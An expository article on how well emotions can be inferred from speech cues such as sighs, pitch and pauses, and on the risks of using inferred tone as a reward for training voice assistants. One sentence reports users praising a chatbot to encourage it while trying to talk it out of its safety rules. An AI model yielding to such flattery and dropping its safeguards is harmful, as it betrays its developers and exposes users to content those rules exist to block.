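# How reliably AI can infer emotions from a user's voice, and what follows for learning preferences from them

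## The steps from a voice to a learned preference

Paralinguistic cues are anything in speech other than the words that may tell a listener something, such as pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, sighs and laughter. Prosody is the pattern of pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing over an utterance. An emotion recogniser is a model trained to assign emotion labels or ratings to recorded speech. Audio language models, which are general language models that take sound as input as well as text, can receive the same cues in ordinary conversation. A developer could therefore treat a user's tone as a sign of whether the user liked the last answer, and train a voice assistant on that sign. Whether this works depends on how well the user's feelings can be inferred from their voice, and on how much those feelings reflect what they thought of the answer.

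Suppose a woman driving to work asks her assistant to move a meeting to Thursday. The assistant replies that the only free slot that day is at eight in the morning. She sighs and says "fine". To get from that sound to a change in its future behaviour, a system needs five inferences:

1. Sound to label: the recogniser marks the clip "frustrated".
2. Label to felt emotion: she really is frustrated.
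3. Feeling to cause: the reply is what frustrated her.
4. Cause to judgement: she thinks it was a poor reply.
5. Judgement to lasting preference: she would want a different kind of reply next time.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. The label is already unreliable. *Sighing in Interaction*, a study of 54 sighs in recordings of American English conversation, includes two that came just before the answer to a question. In the first, a woman chatting with a friend sighs, looks away and answers, and the sigh shows only that she is thinking. In the second, a guest in a news interview sighs and then complains about the topic, and the sigh comes across as exasperation. No perceptible acoustic feature separates the two. The listener tells them apart by what the people are doing, and a recogniser working from a short clip doesn't have that information. Other sighs in the collection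 closed a topic, filled a lapse in the talk, or accepted a chore, as when a student sighed on taking down the last of his algebra problems. The driver's "fine" seems much like the student's sigh.

Going from a label to a feeling is difficult, because people sigh in several emotional states and sometimes without any particular emotion. Listeners recognise relief from sighs almost without error, according to the review *The Nonverbal Communication of Positive Emotions*. But sighs also help restore a normal breathing pattern, whether or not anyone is listening, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*. The link between sighing and feeling varies from person to person. In *Sighing Dynamics as a Candidate Digital Biomarker for Anxiety in Daily Life*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 38 adults wear a shirt that measured their breathing and report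 their anxiety several times a day. They analysed the 33 who supplied enough usable data. Healthy participants tended to sigh more when they felt more anxious, but the link was weaker in participants with anxiety disorders. The study counted any breath at least twice the person's median volume as a sigh, so it provides little evidence about what a microphone would pick up. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that one rule for interpreting sighs will work for everyone.

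Even if the driver is frustrated, the cause may be the traffic. The sigh came straight after the assistant's reply, which is some evidence that the reply caused it, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Sighing in Interaction* summarises an experiment by the psychologist Teigen in which people working on hard puzzles commonly sighed between failed attempts. Users often turn to an assistant when they are stuck, so a sigh that follows a reply may be a response to the problem they are stuck on.

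The reply may also have caused the frustration and still been a good one, as when the assistant correctly reports that the calendar is full and the driver dislikes the news. People can also be pleased by a bad answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied typed reactions in two large collections of conversations with chatbots. In one, gathered from a site where people go to test models, the prompts that led to praise scored lowest for quality. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it further. In the other collection, which was closer to everyday use, the prompts that led to praise scored highest. So praise can be informative, but its meaning depends on who gives it and why, even when users put it into words.

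The last step is from one judgement to a lasting preference. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real chats and had a language model judge which should apply to every user who asks the same thing. It judged that only 47.9% should, and a human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of its verdicts. Their example of the rest is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That correction helps in serving this user, but it doesn't mean that pasta recipes should be vegan for everyone. The driver's dislike of eight o'clock may not even hold for her in general, since she may object this time only because she has a late flight on Wednesday.

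Errors at successive steps compound, but a system can also reach a true conclusion through a mistake. For example, it might wrongly attribute a user's sigh about traffic to the length of its reply, and conclude that the reply was too long when it really was.

### Learning from reactions

Preference learning means training or adapting a system from evidence of which of its outputs people prefer. In the common version, people see two answers to the same request and pick one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer by how much people would probably like it, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The usual link between scores and choices is logistic. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is

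1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs. Both approaches use the same mathematics whether people chose the preferred response after careful reading or a program guessed it from a user's sighs.

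Asking people for ratings interrupts them, so developers look to implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference taken from behaviour that the user did not intend as a rating. In typed chat, this includes rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations turn by turn and found that such feedback made up more than half of the users' later messages in longer conversations. But they also found that simply promoting replies that drew positive reactions and suppressing those that drew negative ones can make a model worse.

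How much a model can learn from feedback depends largely on how specific the feedback is. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave language models the user's own words along with a faulty reply from a real chat, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. Another model did the scoring, and its judgments on these real chats matched human ones only loosely, so the exact sizes of the gains are somewhat uncertain. The improvement itself is plausible, since feedback like "it should be vegan" tells the model what to change. For a controlled test, the same researchers wrote artificial feedback at three levels of detail. The least detailed said only that the answer was wrong, which is the most an AI could learn from a sigh, even if it interpreted the sigh correctly.

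### Context and reward

An assistant can use an inferred feeling as context for its next reply. For example, the recogniser outputs "frustrated", and the assistant adds that Friday afternoon is free if the driver would rather wait. If the reading was wrong, she hears one unnecessary sentence and says no.

The reading can also serve as a reward. It becomes a score for the reply before it, and training makes low-scoring replies rarer. The driver cannot correct the mistake, because she never learns that her sigh was scored. The effect outlasts the drive and, if the developer pools data across users, reaches other people too. Unlike using readings as context, training on them also pushes the assistant towards whatever the recogniser scores as pleasure, which may differ from actual pleasure or from good answers. For example, the driver probably wouldn't have sighed at "I'll see what I can do about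 Thursday", even if that was a worse answer.

Stored memory can make a misreading last without any retraining. If the assistant misreads the driver's voice and writes "dislikes early meetings" into the driver's profile, that error will steer replies for months. The risk depends on whether a reading still affects the choice of replies after the moment has passed, so a profile entry is closer to a reward than to a reading used only in the moment.

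As of April 2024, Hume AI's product page *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertised a voice interface that both responds to pitch and tone and "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". This is the company's own description, and it doesn't show how well the learning worked. An "emotion reward" can also score the system's own voice rather than the user's feelings. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) generated several spoken replies, measured how closely the emotion in each resembled that of a human reference recording, and trained the system to favour the closest over the furthest.

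### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Researchers use "emotion" to mean several things when they label speech. Felt emotion is what the speaker experiences, and researchers usually estimate it by asking the speaker. Expressed emotion is what the voice displays, on purpose or not. When researchers record actors, they assume this is the emotion they asked for. Perceived emotion is what listeners think the speaker feels. An observer label is an emotion rating of a recording by someone other than the speaker. The driver may feel tired, try to express polite acceptance and sound cross to listeners. A recogniser could be right about any one of these and wrong about the other two.

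*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) describes how a listener comes to infer a speaker's emotion. The speaker's inner state changes measurable features of the voice, such as pitch range and intensity. The listener hears the voice as, say, rough or unsteady, and infers an emotion from those impressions. Information can be lost at each stage. The model also separates the "push" of internal changes on the voice from the "pull" of external demands on how a person ought to sound. When someone says "fine" to be polite, their tone is largely the result of pull.

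An acted label, a listener's label and a self-report are thus "observations of different constructs" (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026, *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*). Large collections of speech typically have only observer labels, which often differ from what speakers say they felt.

Many studies rate emotions on two scales instead of naming them. Arousal, which some papers call activation, runs from calm to excited. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, from negative to positive. Rage and elation are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of valence. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, note that arousal comes across mainly through the sound of speech, while valence is more closely tied to the words. This is a problem for learning preferences from tone, because liking or disliking a reply is mostly a matter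 of valence.

### What theories of emotion predict about the voice

Psychologists disagree about how closely vocal patterns correspond to particular feelings. Basic-emotion theories hold that a few emotions, including anger and fear, each have their own brain mechanism and characteristic expression. They predict that angry people will sound much alike and unlike frightened people, though culture and self-control add some variation. Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it is new, whether it is pleasant, and whether it helps or blocks a goal. The voice reflects these evaluations, so two episodes of anger can sound different if the evaluations behind them differed. Nordström, Laukka and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures*, tested part of this idea by asking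 listeners to infer the urgency or pleasantness of a situation from acted speech. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* sets out the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that the brain assembles each emotion as it occurs, from sensations and learned concepts. This theory predicts large variation within each emotion and considerable overlap between emotions, and it treats context as part of the emotion itself. *Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2019) orders the three theories by how consistent they expect expressions to be, from most to least. That paper is about faces, but van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023) draw a similar contrast for speech in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*.

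The evidence has not settled the dispute. *The Mirror to Our Soul* concluded in 2017 that the question was still open, partly because so few studies had recorded intense spontaneous emotion. It said that a failure to find emotion-specific vocal patterns in natural speech would count against the basic-emotion view and some appraisal theories. If basic-emotion theories are right, the driver's assistant could identify her frustration from the sound of her voice, given a good enough recogniser. If appraisal theories are right, it might detect that something had blocked a goal. If emotions are constructed, it would need to know about the traffic, the calendar and her habits before it could infer much from the sound.

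Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri distinguish three properties that a recogniser needs in a vocal pattern. The pattern has reliability if the same emotion regularly produces it, specificity if only one emotion produces it, and validity if the speaker is actually in that emotional state. They examined reliability and specificity but left out validity because it is hard to estimate. An assistant has to infer the feeling from the sound, so reliability alone is of little use to it. A sigh would be poor evidence of frustration if relief and boredom also produced sighs, even if frustration always did.

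### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it means little without the chance level. Giordano and colleagues analysed 6,902 acted Italian clips covering seven emotions in equal numbers, each judged by five listeners. Single judgements matched the acted emotion 66.4% of the time. Random guessing among seven options would give 14.3%, so this is a strong result. The same figure would be modest with two options, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the most common of the five votes raised the match to 79.1%, so a figure for "human accuracy" depends on whether it counts single judgements or combined ones.

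Accuracy also overstates a recogniser's performance when one category dominates. If 90 of a user's 100 turns are neutral and 10 are frustrated, a recogniser that always outputs "neutral" is 90% accurate but never finds a frustrated turn. Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, makes this failure visible. For each category, precision is the share of turns the recogniser assigns to it that belong there, recall is the share of the category's turns that it finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, when Liu and colleagues prompted a language model to spot feedback in full conversations, its precision was 61.1% and its recall was 35.9%, which gives an F1 of 0.45. The always-neutral recogniser has an F1 of 0.95 for neutral and 0 for frustrated, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47. Some papers instead report unweighted average recall, the plain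 average of the recalls for each category, which is 50% for the always-neutral recogniser.

Two people labelling the same clips will agree sometimes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 80 of 100 replies "pleased", they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the most they could have achieved, so if they agree on 84 replies, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. In Liu and colleagues, two authors reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which of six labels it deserved. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues, model and human verdicts on real chats matched only loosely, with a kappa of 0.24. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and allows more than two annotators. For the Italian clips it was 0.476.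 A high value on either measure shows that annotators apply a label consistently, but not what the label stands for, since five listeners may all agree that a driver sounds cross when the driver is tired.

For ratings on a scale, such as arousal, researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2·r·sx·sy / (sx² + sy² + (mx − my)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, sx and sy are their standard deviations, and mx and my are their means. A CCC of 1 means the ratings are identical, and 0 means no agreement. Suppose a recogniser rates every clip exactly one point too calm. The correlation is still 1, but if both standard deviations are 1, the CCC is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

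This property makes the CCC useful for detecting systematic misreading, which is error in the same direction for a kind of speaker, reply or situation, so that more data does not average it out. But the CCC alone does not show whether the direction of the error differs between groups. Suppose a second recogniser rates half the speakers one point too calm and the other half one point too excited, and the true ratings in each half have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. The overall means now match, but the recogniser's ratings are more spread out than the true ones, and the CCC is again 0.67. A developer can tell the two recognisers apart by calculating the average signed error for each group. The first is one point too calm in both groups, while the second errs in opposite directions.

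## Listening experiments on pitch, loudness and voice quality

The driver's frustration can change how her "fine" sounds only by changing how her body produces speech. To speak, she pushes air up from her lungs, and the pressure makes her vocal folds vibrate, typically around 200 times a second for a woman and 120 for a man. Listeners hear that rate as pitch. Tighter folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch, and more air pressure makes the voice louder. Voice quality covers most other features of the sound, such as whether a voice is breathy, rough, thin or bright (having a lot of its energy at high frequencies). It depends on how the folds open and close and on the shape of the throat and mouth.

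Arousal can affect pitch, loudness and voice quality. One effect of arousal is to raise the air pressure below the larynx, which may alter both loudness and pitch, according to *Emotional and Interactional Prosody across Animal Communication Systems*. Juslin and Laukka (2003) write in their review, *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, that anger also tenses the muscles of the larynx, which changes voice quality.

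Changes in breathing and muscle tension could explain how the voice reveals arousal, but they explain less well how it could reveal valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Rage and elation both speed up breathing and tense the muscles, and so does running for a train. For the voice to reveal valence, pleasant and unpleasant feelings would have to affect the body differently even at the same level of arousal. The appraisal theorist Klaus Scherer predicted that judging an event pleasant or unpleasant has its own effect on the muscles that produce speech, and that some evaluations also alter the voice through changes in saliva.

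Juslin and Laukka, who favour the basic-emotion view, concede that the evidence for a distinct bodily pattern behind each emotion is mixed, but they argue that positive findings should count for more than negative ones. Bodily measurements are noisy, so a study can easily miss a real pattern, but noise would rarely produce the same pattern in several studies. The argument is fair if journals publish negative findings about as readily as positive ones, which they may not.

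### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, an actor speaks the same sentence several times, expressing a different emotion each time. Listeners hear the recordings and choose an emotion from a list, a format called forced choice. Since the words stay the same, differences in the listeners' answers should come from the voice. Many experimenters use nonsense such as "I nestered the flugs", which sounds like English but gives no hint of an emotion. Researchers then measure the recordings to find out which acoustic features go with which emotion.

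In *Vocal Cues in Emotion Encoding and Decoding*, Scherer, Banse and colleagues (1991) had four radio actors portray anger, sadness, joy, fear and disgust, and played the recordings to several groups of listeners. The listeners did relatively poorly on disgust. For the other four emotions, they chose the intended one 62.8% of the time on average.

Banse and Scherer published a larger study in 1996, which became the field's standard reference. Twelve professional actors portrayed 14 emotions, including both "hot" and "cold" anger. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reports that Banse and Scherer measured 29 acoustic features and identified the 16 that best predicted which emotion listeners would hear. Of those 16, four described pitch, one speech rate, one loudness and ten voice quality, so a system that tracks only pitch and loudness would miss much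 of what listeners use.

Experiments differ in how many options they offer, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Juslin and Laukka therefore converted each result to an index called pi, which expresses it as if there had been only two options:

pi = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2))

The score is calculated from the share of correct answers and the number of options, with chance at 0.5 and perfect performance at 1. Listeners averaged 0.90 for speakers from their own culture, which is equivalent to 69% correct with five options. The lowest score in any of the 73 experiments, 13 of which used music, was 0.69.

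The index doesn't correct for response bias. A listener who answers "angry" to everything gets every angry clip right. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, corrected for this with a score that amounts to recall multiplied by precision. With four equally common emotions, a listener who always answers "angry" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25 for anger, and so scores 0.25. Their 24 Canadian listeners averaged 0.77 on nonsense sentences in English, and their 23 Chinese listeners averaged 0.78 on nonsense sentences in Mandarin. These scores are too high for response bias alone to explain why listeners agree with actors' intentions.

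Zhang and Pell also split the recordings into strong and weak expressions. Among the Canadians listening to English, the score for anger fell from 0.88 for strong expressions to 0.73 for weak ones, and the score for happiness fell from 0.85 to 0.56. Among the Chinese listening to Mandarin, the score for happiness fell from 0.87 to 0.69. Weak happiness was the hardest expression for both groups to recognise in their own language. If an assistant's reply pleases the driver, her voice will probably express it weakly, because routine tasks like adding a calendar entry rarely make people very happy.

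### Acoustic profiles and their overlap

The table gives profiles from Banse and Scherer's study, as Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues summarise them. A dash means the summary doesn't mention that cue for that emotion.

| Emotion the actor portrayed | Pitch level | Pitch movement | Loudness | Voice quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot anger | High | Limited | – | Bright |
| Cold anger | No clear profile | | | |
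| Panic fear | High | Limited | – | – |
| Anxiety | Middle | Limited | Quiet | – |
| Sadness | – | – | Quiet | Thin |
| Elation | High | Some | – | – |
| Happiness | No clear profile | | | |

Hot anger, panic fear and elation all raise the pitch of the voice. In these descriptions, only a brighter voice separates hot anger from panic, and only a little more pitch movement separates elation from panic. A high voice therefore suggests that the speaker is excited, but is weak evidence of whether they are delighted or furious. Similarly, Juslin and Laukka note that a louder voice often but not always signals anger, and that loudness also rises with the intensity of the anger.

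The contrast between happiness and sadness is easier to hear, but those emotions usually differ in arousal as well as valence. In *Beyond semantics*, a study of recited poetry, speakers raised their pitch and sped up to express joy, and lowered their pitch and slowed down to express sorrow. Their voices also vibrated less regularly when expressing sorrow, which may sound rough or breathy. A system trained on such recordings could seem to detect valence when it was detecting arousal, and might then mistake an angry user for a happy one.

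Barabanschikov, Suvorova and Malionok (2024) presented short clips of ten actors portraying 14 emotional states to two groups of 72 women. One group saw and heard the clips, while the other only heard them. The audio-only group was less accurate on average, its answers varied more, and its judgements depended more closely on the level of arousal in the portrayed state.

The table also shows that a single word can cover different voices. Panic is high-pitched, while anxiety is quiet and in the middle of the pitch range. Juslin and Laukka's review puts both under "fear", and both "irritated" and "rage" under "anger", because researchers had used so many different words. An average profile for "fear" or "anger" may therefore describe few actual speakers. The states without a clear profile in Banse and Scherer's data included happiness, cold anger and interest, which are closer to what people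 are likely to feel towards an assistant than panic or rage are.

Pleasant feelings don't all sound alike either. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues describe research in which joy and amusement raised pitch while admiration lowered it, and people spoke faster when expressing joy but slower when expressing pleasure. An assistant that learned to identify happiness by a high, fast voice would miss users who were quietly satisfied.

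Researchers now have standard sets of 62 and 88 acoustic measures, and some also track how pitch rises and falls over a sentence, which can improve classification. Even so, Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues reviewed the research published since 1996 and found no definitive description of how any specific emotion sounds, a result they call "unexpected and probably disappointing". They also describe an analysis of 3,000 minutes of emotional speech in which the link between sound and emotion varied from one collection of recordings to another.

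No fixed rule yet translates vocal cues into emotions, perhaps partly because a cue's meaning depends on the kind of sound it occurs in. *Human nonverbal vocalizations*, which used synthetic voices to alter one property at a time, found that roughness can mean different things in different types of vocalisation. Listeners do still use these cues. When researchers gradually morphed one emotional recording into another, such as happiness into sadness, listeners' judgements shifted as pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality changed.

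### How the list of answers affects accuracy

Forced choice can make listeners look better at recognising emotions than they are. Suppose a listener can hear only arousal, meaning whether a speaker is agitated or calm, and must choose between anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. If the clip sounds agitated, she guesses among the first three, and if calm, between the last two. With equal numbers of each kind of clip, she will be right 40% of the time, twice the chance level, and score 0.73 on the pi index. The average in Juslin and Laukka's review is well above that, at 0.90, so listeners seem to hear more than arousal in acted voices. The lowest result, 0.69, is about what arousal alone could produce.

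The choice of answer options can also remove a distinction that an assistant needs to make. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013) tested laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, using nine positive emotions in one experiment and nine negative ones in another. "Positive surprise" was an option in the first and "negative surprise" in the second, so listeners never had to tell the two apart. An assistant would have to do so to know whether a user's "oh!" expressed pleasant or unpleasant surprise.

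Accuracy also depends on how finely the list divides feelings. Laukka and colleagues' listeners recognised happiness 36% of the time and amusement 32% of the time, often mistaking one for the other. Rescoring the same answers so that either counted as correct for both emotions raised the figure to 60%. The merged category may be good enough for a system that only has to detect whether a user is pleased, but its score doesn't measure accuracy on finer distinctions.

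These experiments often leave out speech that expresses no particular emotion. Zhang and Pell let listeners answer "neutral", but every clip in their test expressed anger, fear, happiness or sadness. The scores therefore don't measure how often people hear an emotion in a voice that isn't expressing one. Most of what people say to an assistant is probably close to neutral, so that error rate could matter more than any of the published ones.

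Before the main test, researchers commonly discard recordings whose emotion a first group of listeners failed to recognise. Zhang and Pell chose the clips that native listeners had recognised best in earlier tests, where accuracy for the English ones averaged 90%. This filtering suits studies of how people respond to clear expressions, but it raises accuracy. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues add that it narrows the range of voices and so biases the measured link between sound and emotion. Johnstone, Banse and Scherer (1995), in *Acoustic Profiles in Prototypical Vocal Expressions of Emotion*, reanalysed a large set of acted recordings and found that well-recognised and poorly recognised portrayals differed in how similar and how variable their acoustic profiles were. A profile built only from clear recordings may therefore fit unclear ones badly, which is a problem for a real assistant because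 it can't discard unclear speech.

### Acted and spontaneous speech

Of the 104 studies of speech in Juslin and Laukka's review, 90 used acted portrayals and only 12 used natural speech. Several of those 12 analysed radio recordings of pilots in flight accidents, which are very different from everyday conversation. The review reports that listeners recognised natural expressions well above chance. But it lists listener judgements of natural recordings for only five of the 12 studies, and only one of those, which used speech from television and radio, included more than a few speakers. The review therefore provides some evidence that people can hear emotions in natural speech, but little evidence about how often they can.

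Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found acoustic differences between acted and spontaneous recordings. Actors may exaggerate or fall back on stereotypes of how an angry or sad person sounds. Using untrained speakers doesn't necessarily help, since they are also acting when a researcher asks them to sound sad, and they may do it less convincingly. *The wisdom of the body* (Juslin, Harmat and Laukka, 2018) reports that listeners' bodily arousal differs depending on whether a vocal emotion is spontaneous or posed.

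Researchers have reasonable grounds for using actors. They know which emotion an actor intended, and they can compare the same person saying the same words in several ways, which natural recordings rarely allow. Many researchers also assume that people model posed expressions on natural ones, which would make acted speech an exaggerated version of natural speech, though Juslin and Laukka accept that nobody knew how closely the two resembled each other. Scherer and Bänziger, as reported by Laukka and colleagues, argue that actors rely less on stereotypes if they receive a realistic scenario and try to feel the emotion. Laukka and colleagues therefore asked their actors to recall similar moments from their own lives. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues also suggest selecting recordings by how authentic they sound, as well as, or instead of, how recognisable the emotions are.

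These measures probably make acted speech more realistic, but the actors were still trying to convey an emotion to someone, which is the main difference from an assistant's situation. Juslin and Laukka define communication as requiring this intention, and they exclude information that a speaker gives away unwittingly. A developer who treats tone as implicit feedback relies largely on this unwitting information. The driver isn't trying to tell her assistant anything when she sighs, so success at reading deliberate signals is only indirect evidence that anyone could read her sigh.

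### Applying group results to one speaker

Even if natural speech were as easy to read as acted speech, accuracy in an experiment would overstate how far to trust a judgement that someone feels a rare emotion. Suppose the driver is frustrated in 50 of 1,000 turns. A listener identifies 70% of the frustrated turns and wrongly hears frustration in 7.5% of the rest, which is what 70% accuracy with five options would imply if errors spread evenly over the other four. The listener will correctly mark 35 turns as frustrated and wrongly mark about 71, so only about a third of the "frustrated" labels will be right. In an experiment where all five emotions were equally common, 70% of the same listener's "frustrated" labels would be right, because frustration would be more common.

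It also helps to know how the person normally speaks. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues note that sad speech tends to be lower than happy speech from the same speaker, but that this doesn't establish how much lower a voice must be to sound sad. An assistant might mistake a new user's naturally low, quiet voice for sadness. It could avoid some of these mistakes by learning each user's usual pitch and loudness over many conversations and looking for departures from them, though a departure could still come from a cold or a noisy road.

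Listeners don't seem to assume that speakers feel less than their voices express. Zhang and Pell used sentences that speakers had produced on request in a recording booth, and asked listeners how strongly each speaker was actually feeling the emotion. The listeners rated the feeling as at least as strong as its expression in the voice.

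## Experiments on hesitation, pauses and reply time

The driver also pauses before saying "fine". A system can easily time this pause, but interpreting it is harder. Most experiments that connect pauses to a state of mind are about how sure people are of a fact, but being sure doesn't mean approving, since a person can be quite sure that a recommendation is bad.

### Delay and the feeling of knowing

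In 1993, the psychologists Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 general-knowledge questions each, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The right answers were single words, so the students had no sentence to plan, and a delay mostly reflected the search for the answer. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) reports that students who began without a filler ("uh" or "um") gave their answer an average of 2.23 seconds after the question ended, compared with 2.65 seconds when they began with "uh" and 8.83 seconds when they began with "um". The students said "um" before they had found the answer, so they seem to have had some idea of how long the search would take.

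People take longer to answer factual questions when they have a weaker sense that they know the answer, according to *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015). Psychologists call this sense the feeling of knowing.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated Smith and Clark's experiment and then played the replies to listeners, who judged whether each speaker knew the answer. Listeners thought a speaker who gave an answer was less likely to know it if the reply came after a long delay or ended with a rising tone. If the speaker gave no answer, a long delay made listeners think the speaker was more likely to know it. This makes sense, because someone who says "I can't remember" after five seconds may have been close to remembering, while someone who says "no idea" at once probably has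 none. The pattern was the same when they edited recordings so that the same reply came after either one second or five, so the delay itself was affecting the listeners. An "um" or "uh" in the pause strengthened both effects. An assistant that treated every delay as a sign of ignorance would therefore misread people who pause and then give no answer.

### What "uh" and "um" indicate

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words that speakers use to announce a delay, with "uh" for a short one and "um" for a long one. Their main evidence comes from 50 British conversations in which most speakers didn't know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. The difference also appeared in answering machine messages, where nobody could interrupt. This counts against the older idea that speakers use fillers only to keep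 their turn.

The alternative view is that fillers are involuntary symptoms of trouble in speaking. Brennan and Williams found no sign that "um" and "uh" differed in meaning for their listeners. Both findings could be right, since a speaker's choice of filler could reflect the length of a delay even if listeners ignored it. The dispute matters little to an assistant, because on either view a filler shows that the speaker needs time, but not why. Clark and Fox Tree found fillers in delays "of almost any type", including when speakers were searching for a word, correcting a name or deciding what to say. One woman, offered vermouth, whisky or wine, replied "uh, oh dear". She was having trouble choosing, but she may have liked all three.

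People may also hesitate more when they talk to a machine. The answering-machine messages contained about six fillers per 100 words (319 in 5,000), while the conversations contained about two (3,904 in 170,000), though the conversation count leaves out the speakers who knew about the recording. The messages are decades old and callers may have found the machines awkward, so the difference may be smaller for people who use an assistant every day.

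### Rising endings and slow speech

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, studied which patterns of speech people hear as doubtful or dishonest. They randomly varied the pitch, loudness and timing of made-up words. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these sounds in each of two sessions a week apart. In one session they chose which of each pair sounded more certain, and in the other which sounded more dishonest. The researchers compared the chosen sounds with the rejected ones to work out what the listeners were responding to.

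Listeners used almost the same cues to judge doubt and lying. They judged a speaker to be doubtful or lying if the pitch rose at the end, the syllables started softly and the speech was slow. Average pitch had no reliable effect. English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French judged certainty in the same way as French speakers did. But when the researchers asked people directly how someone sounds when they are certain or lying, people disagreed about most features, so a developer couldn't recover these rules by asking users how they interpret a voice.

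The context changed what listeners concluded about honesty. In a second study, one group of 20 learned that the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and 17 of them heard the rising, soft, slow pattern as less certain. Another group of 20 learned that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of them heard the same pattern as lying, but seven heard the opposite pattern as lying, presumably because they expected a bluffer to sound confident. The other five didn't reliably distinguish the two.

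These experiments measured how people judge artificial sounds, and didn't test whether people who are in doubt or lying actually speak that way. Goupil and colleagues suspect the pattern comes from mental effort, which has many causes besides doubt and deceit. They also point out that in some dialects ordinary statements often end with a rising pitch. An assistant that took every rising "okay?" as doubt could consistently misread speakers of those dialects.

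### Other causes of a delay

A speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds (ms) to find and encode a single word, and well over a second to build a sentence from scratch, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. Yet the most common gap between speakers is only about 200 ms, because people start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. If an assistant puts the important information at the end of a long answer, the user can't start planning early, and the gap will probably grow. The length of the user's own reply may also affect the gap. People who take longer to begin an utterance also tend to pause longer within it, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Prosody* attributes both to planning.

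Politeness can also delay a reply. People usually accept an offer quickly but delay a refusal with a silence, an "uhm" or a "well". Conversation analysts call the refusal "dispreferred", meaning that it goes against the kind of answer the question is set up for. The term doesn't refer to what anyone wants. Bögels and colleagues point out that a person may feel obliged to offer their last chocolate to someone while hoping for a "no". In one study of English that they cite, about two thirds of replies that came after 700 ms or more were dispreferred.

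Listeners seem to expect a quick answer to be "yes". Bögels and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 32 Dutch speakers as they heard questions from real telephone calls, each followed by a "yes" or "no". When the answer came after 300 ms, "no" produced a stronger response than "yes", of a kind researchers associate with unexpected words. When it came after a second, the difference had disappeared. But this evidence comes from conversations between people, and users may feel less need to soften a refusal to a machine.

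A person may also reply late because they didn't hear or weren't paying attention, as the linguist N. J. Enfield says in an interview republished on Pocket. Someone using a second language may need longer to understand the assistant and find words for a reply. A person who stutters may know immediately what they want to say but be unable to start saying it.

Some of the measured delay may come from the connection rather than the user. Suppose a server starts its clock when it sends the end of a reply and stops it when the user's speech arrives. If sound takes 300 ms to travel each way, an ordinary gap of 200 ms will measure as 800 ms, which is long enough to be mistaken for hesitation before a refusal. The assistant's timing can also cause pauses. If it replies slowly, the user's attention may drift. If it interrupts, the user may stop and wait to see whether it has finished.

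### Reply time in ten languages

Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. Speakers of all ten avoided talking at the same time and kept silences short. The average gap between a yes-or-no question and its response was 208 ms. The average for each language ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

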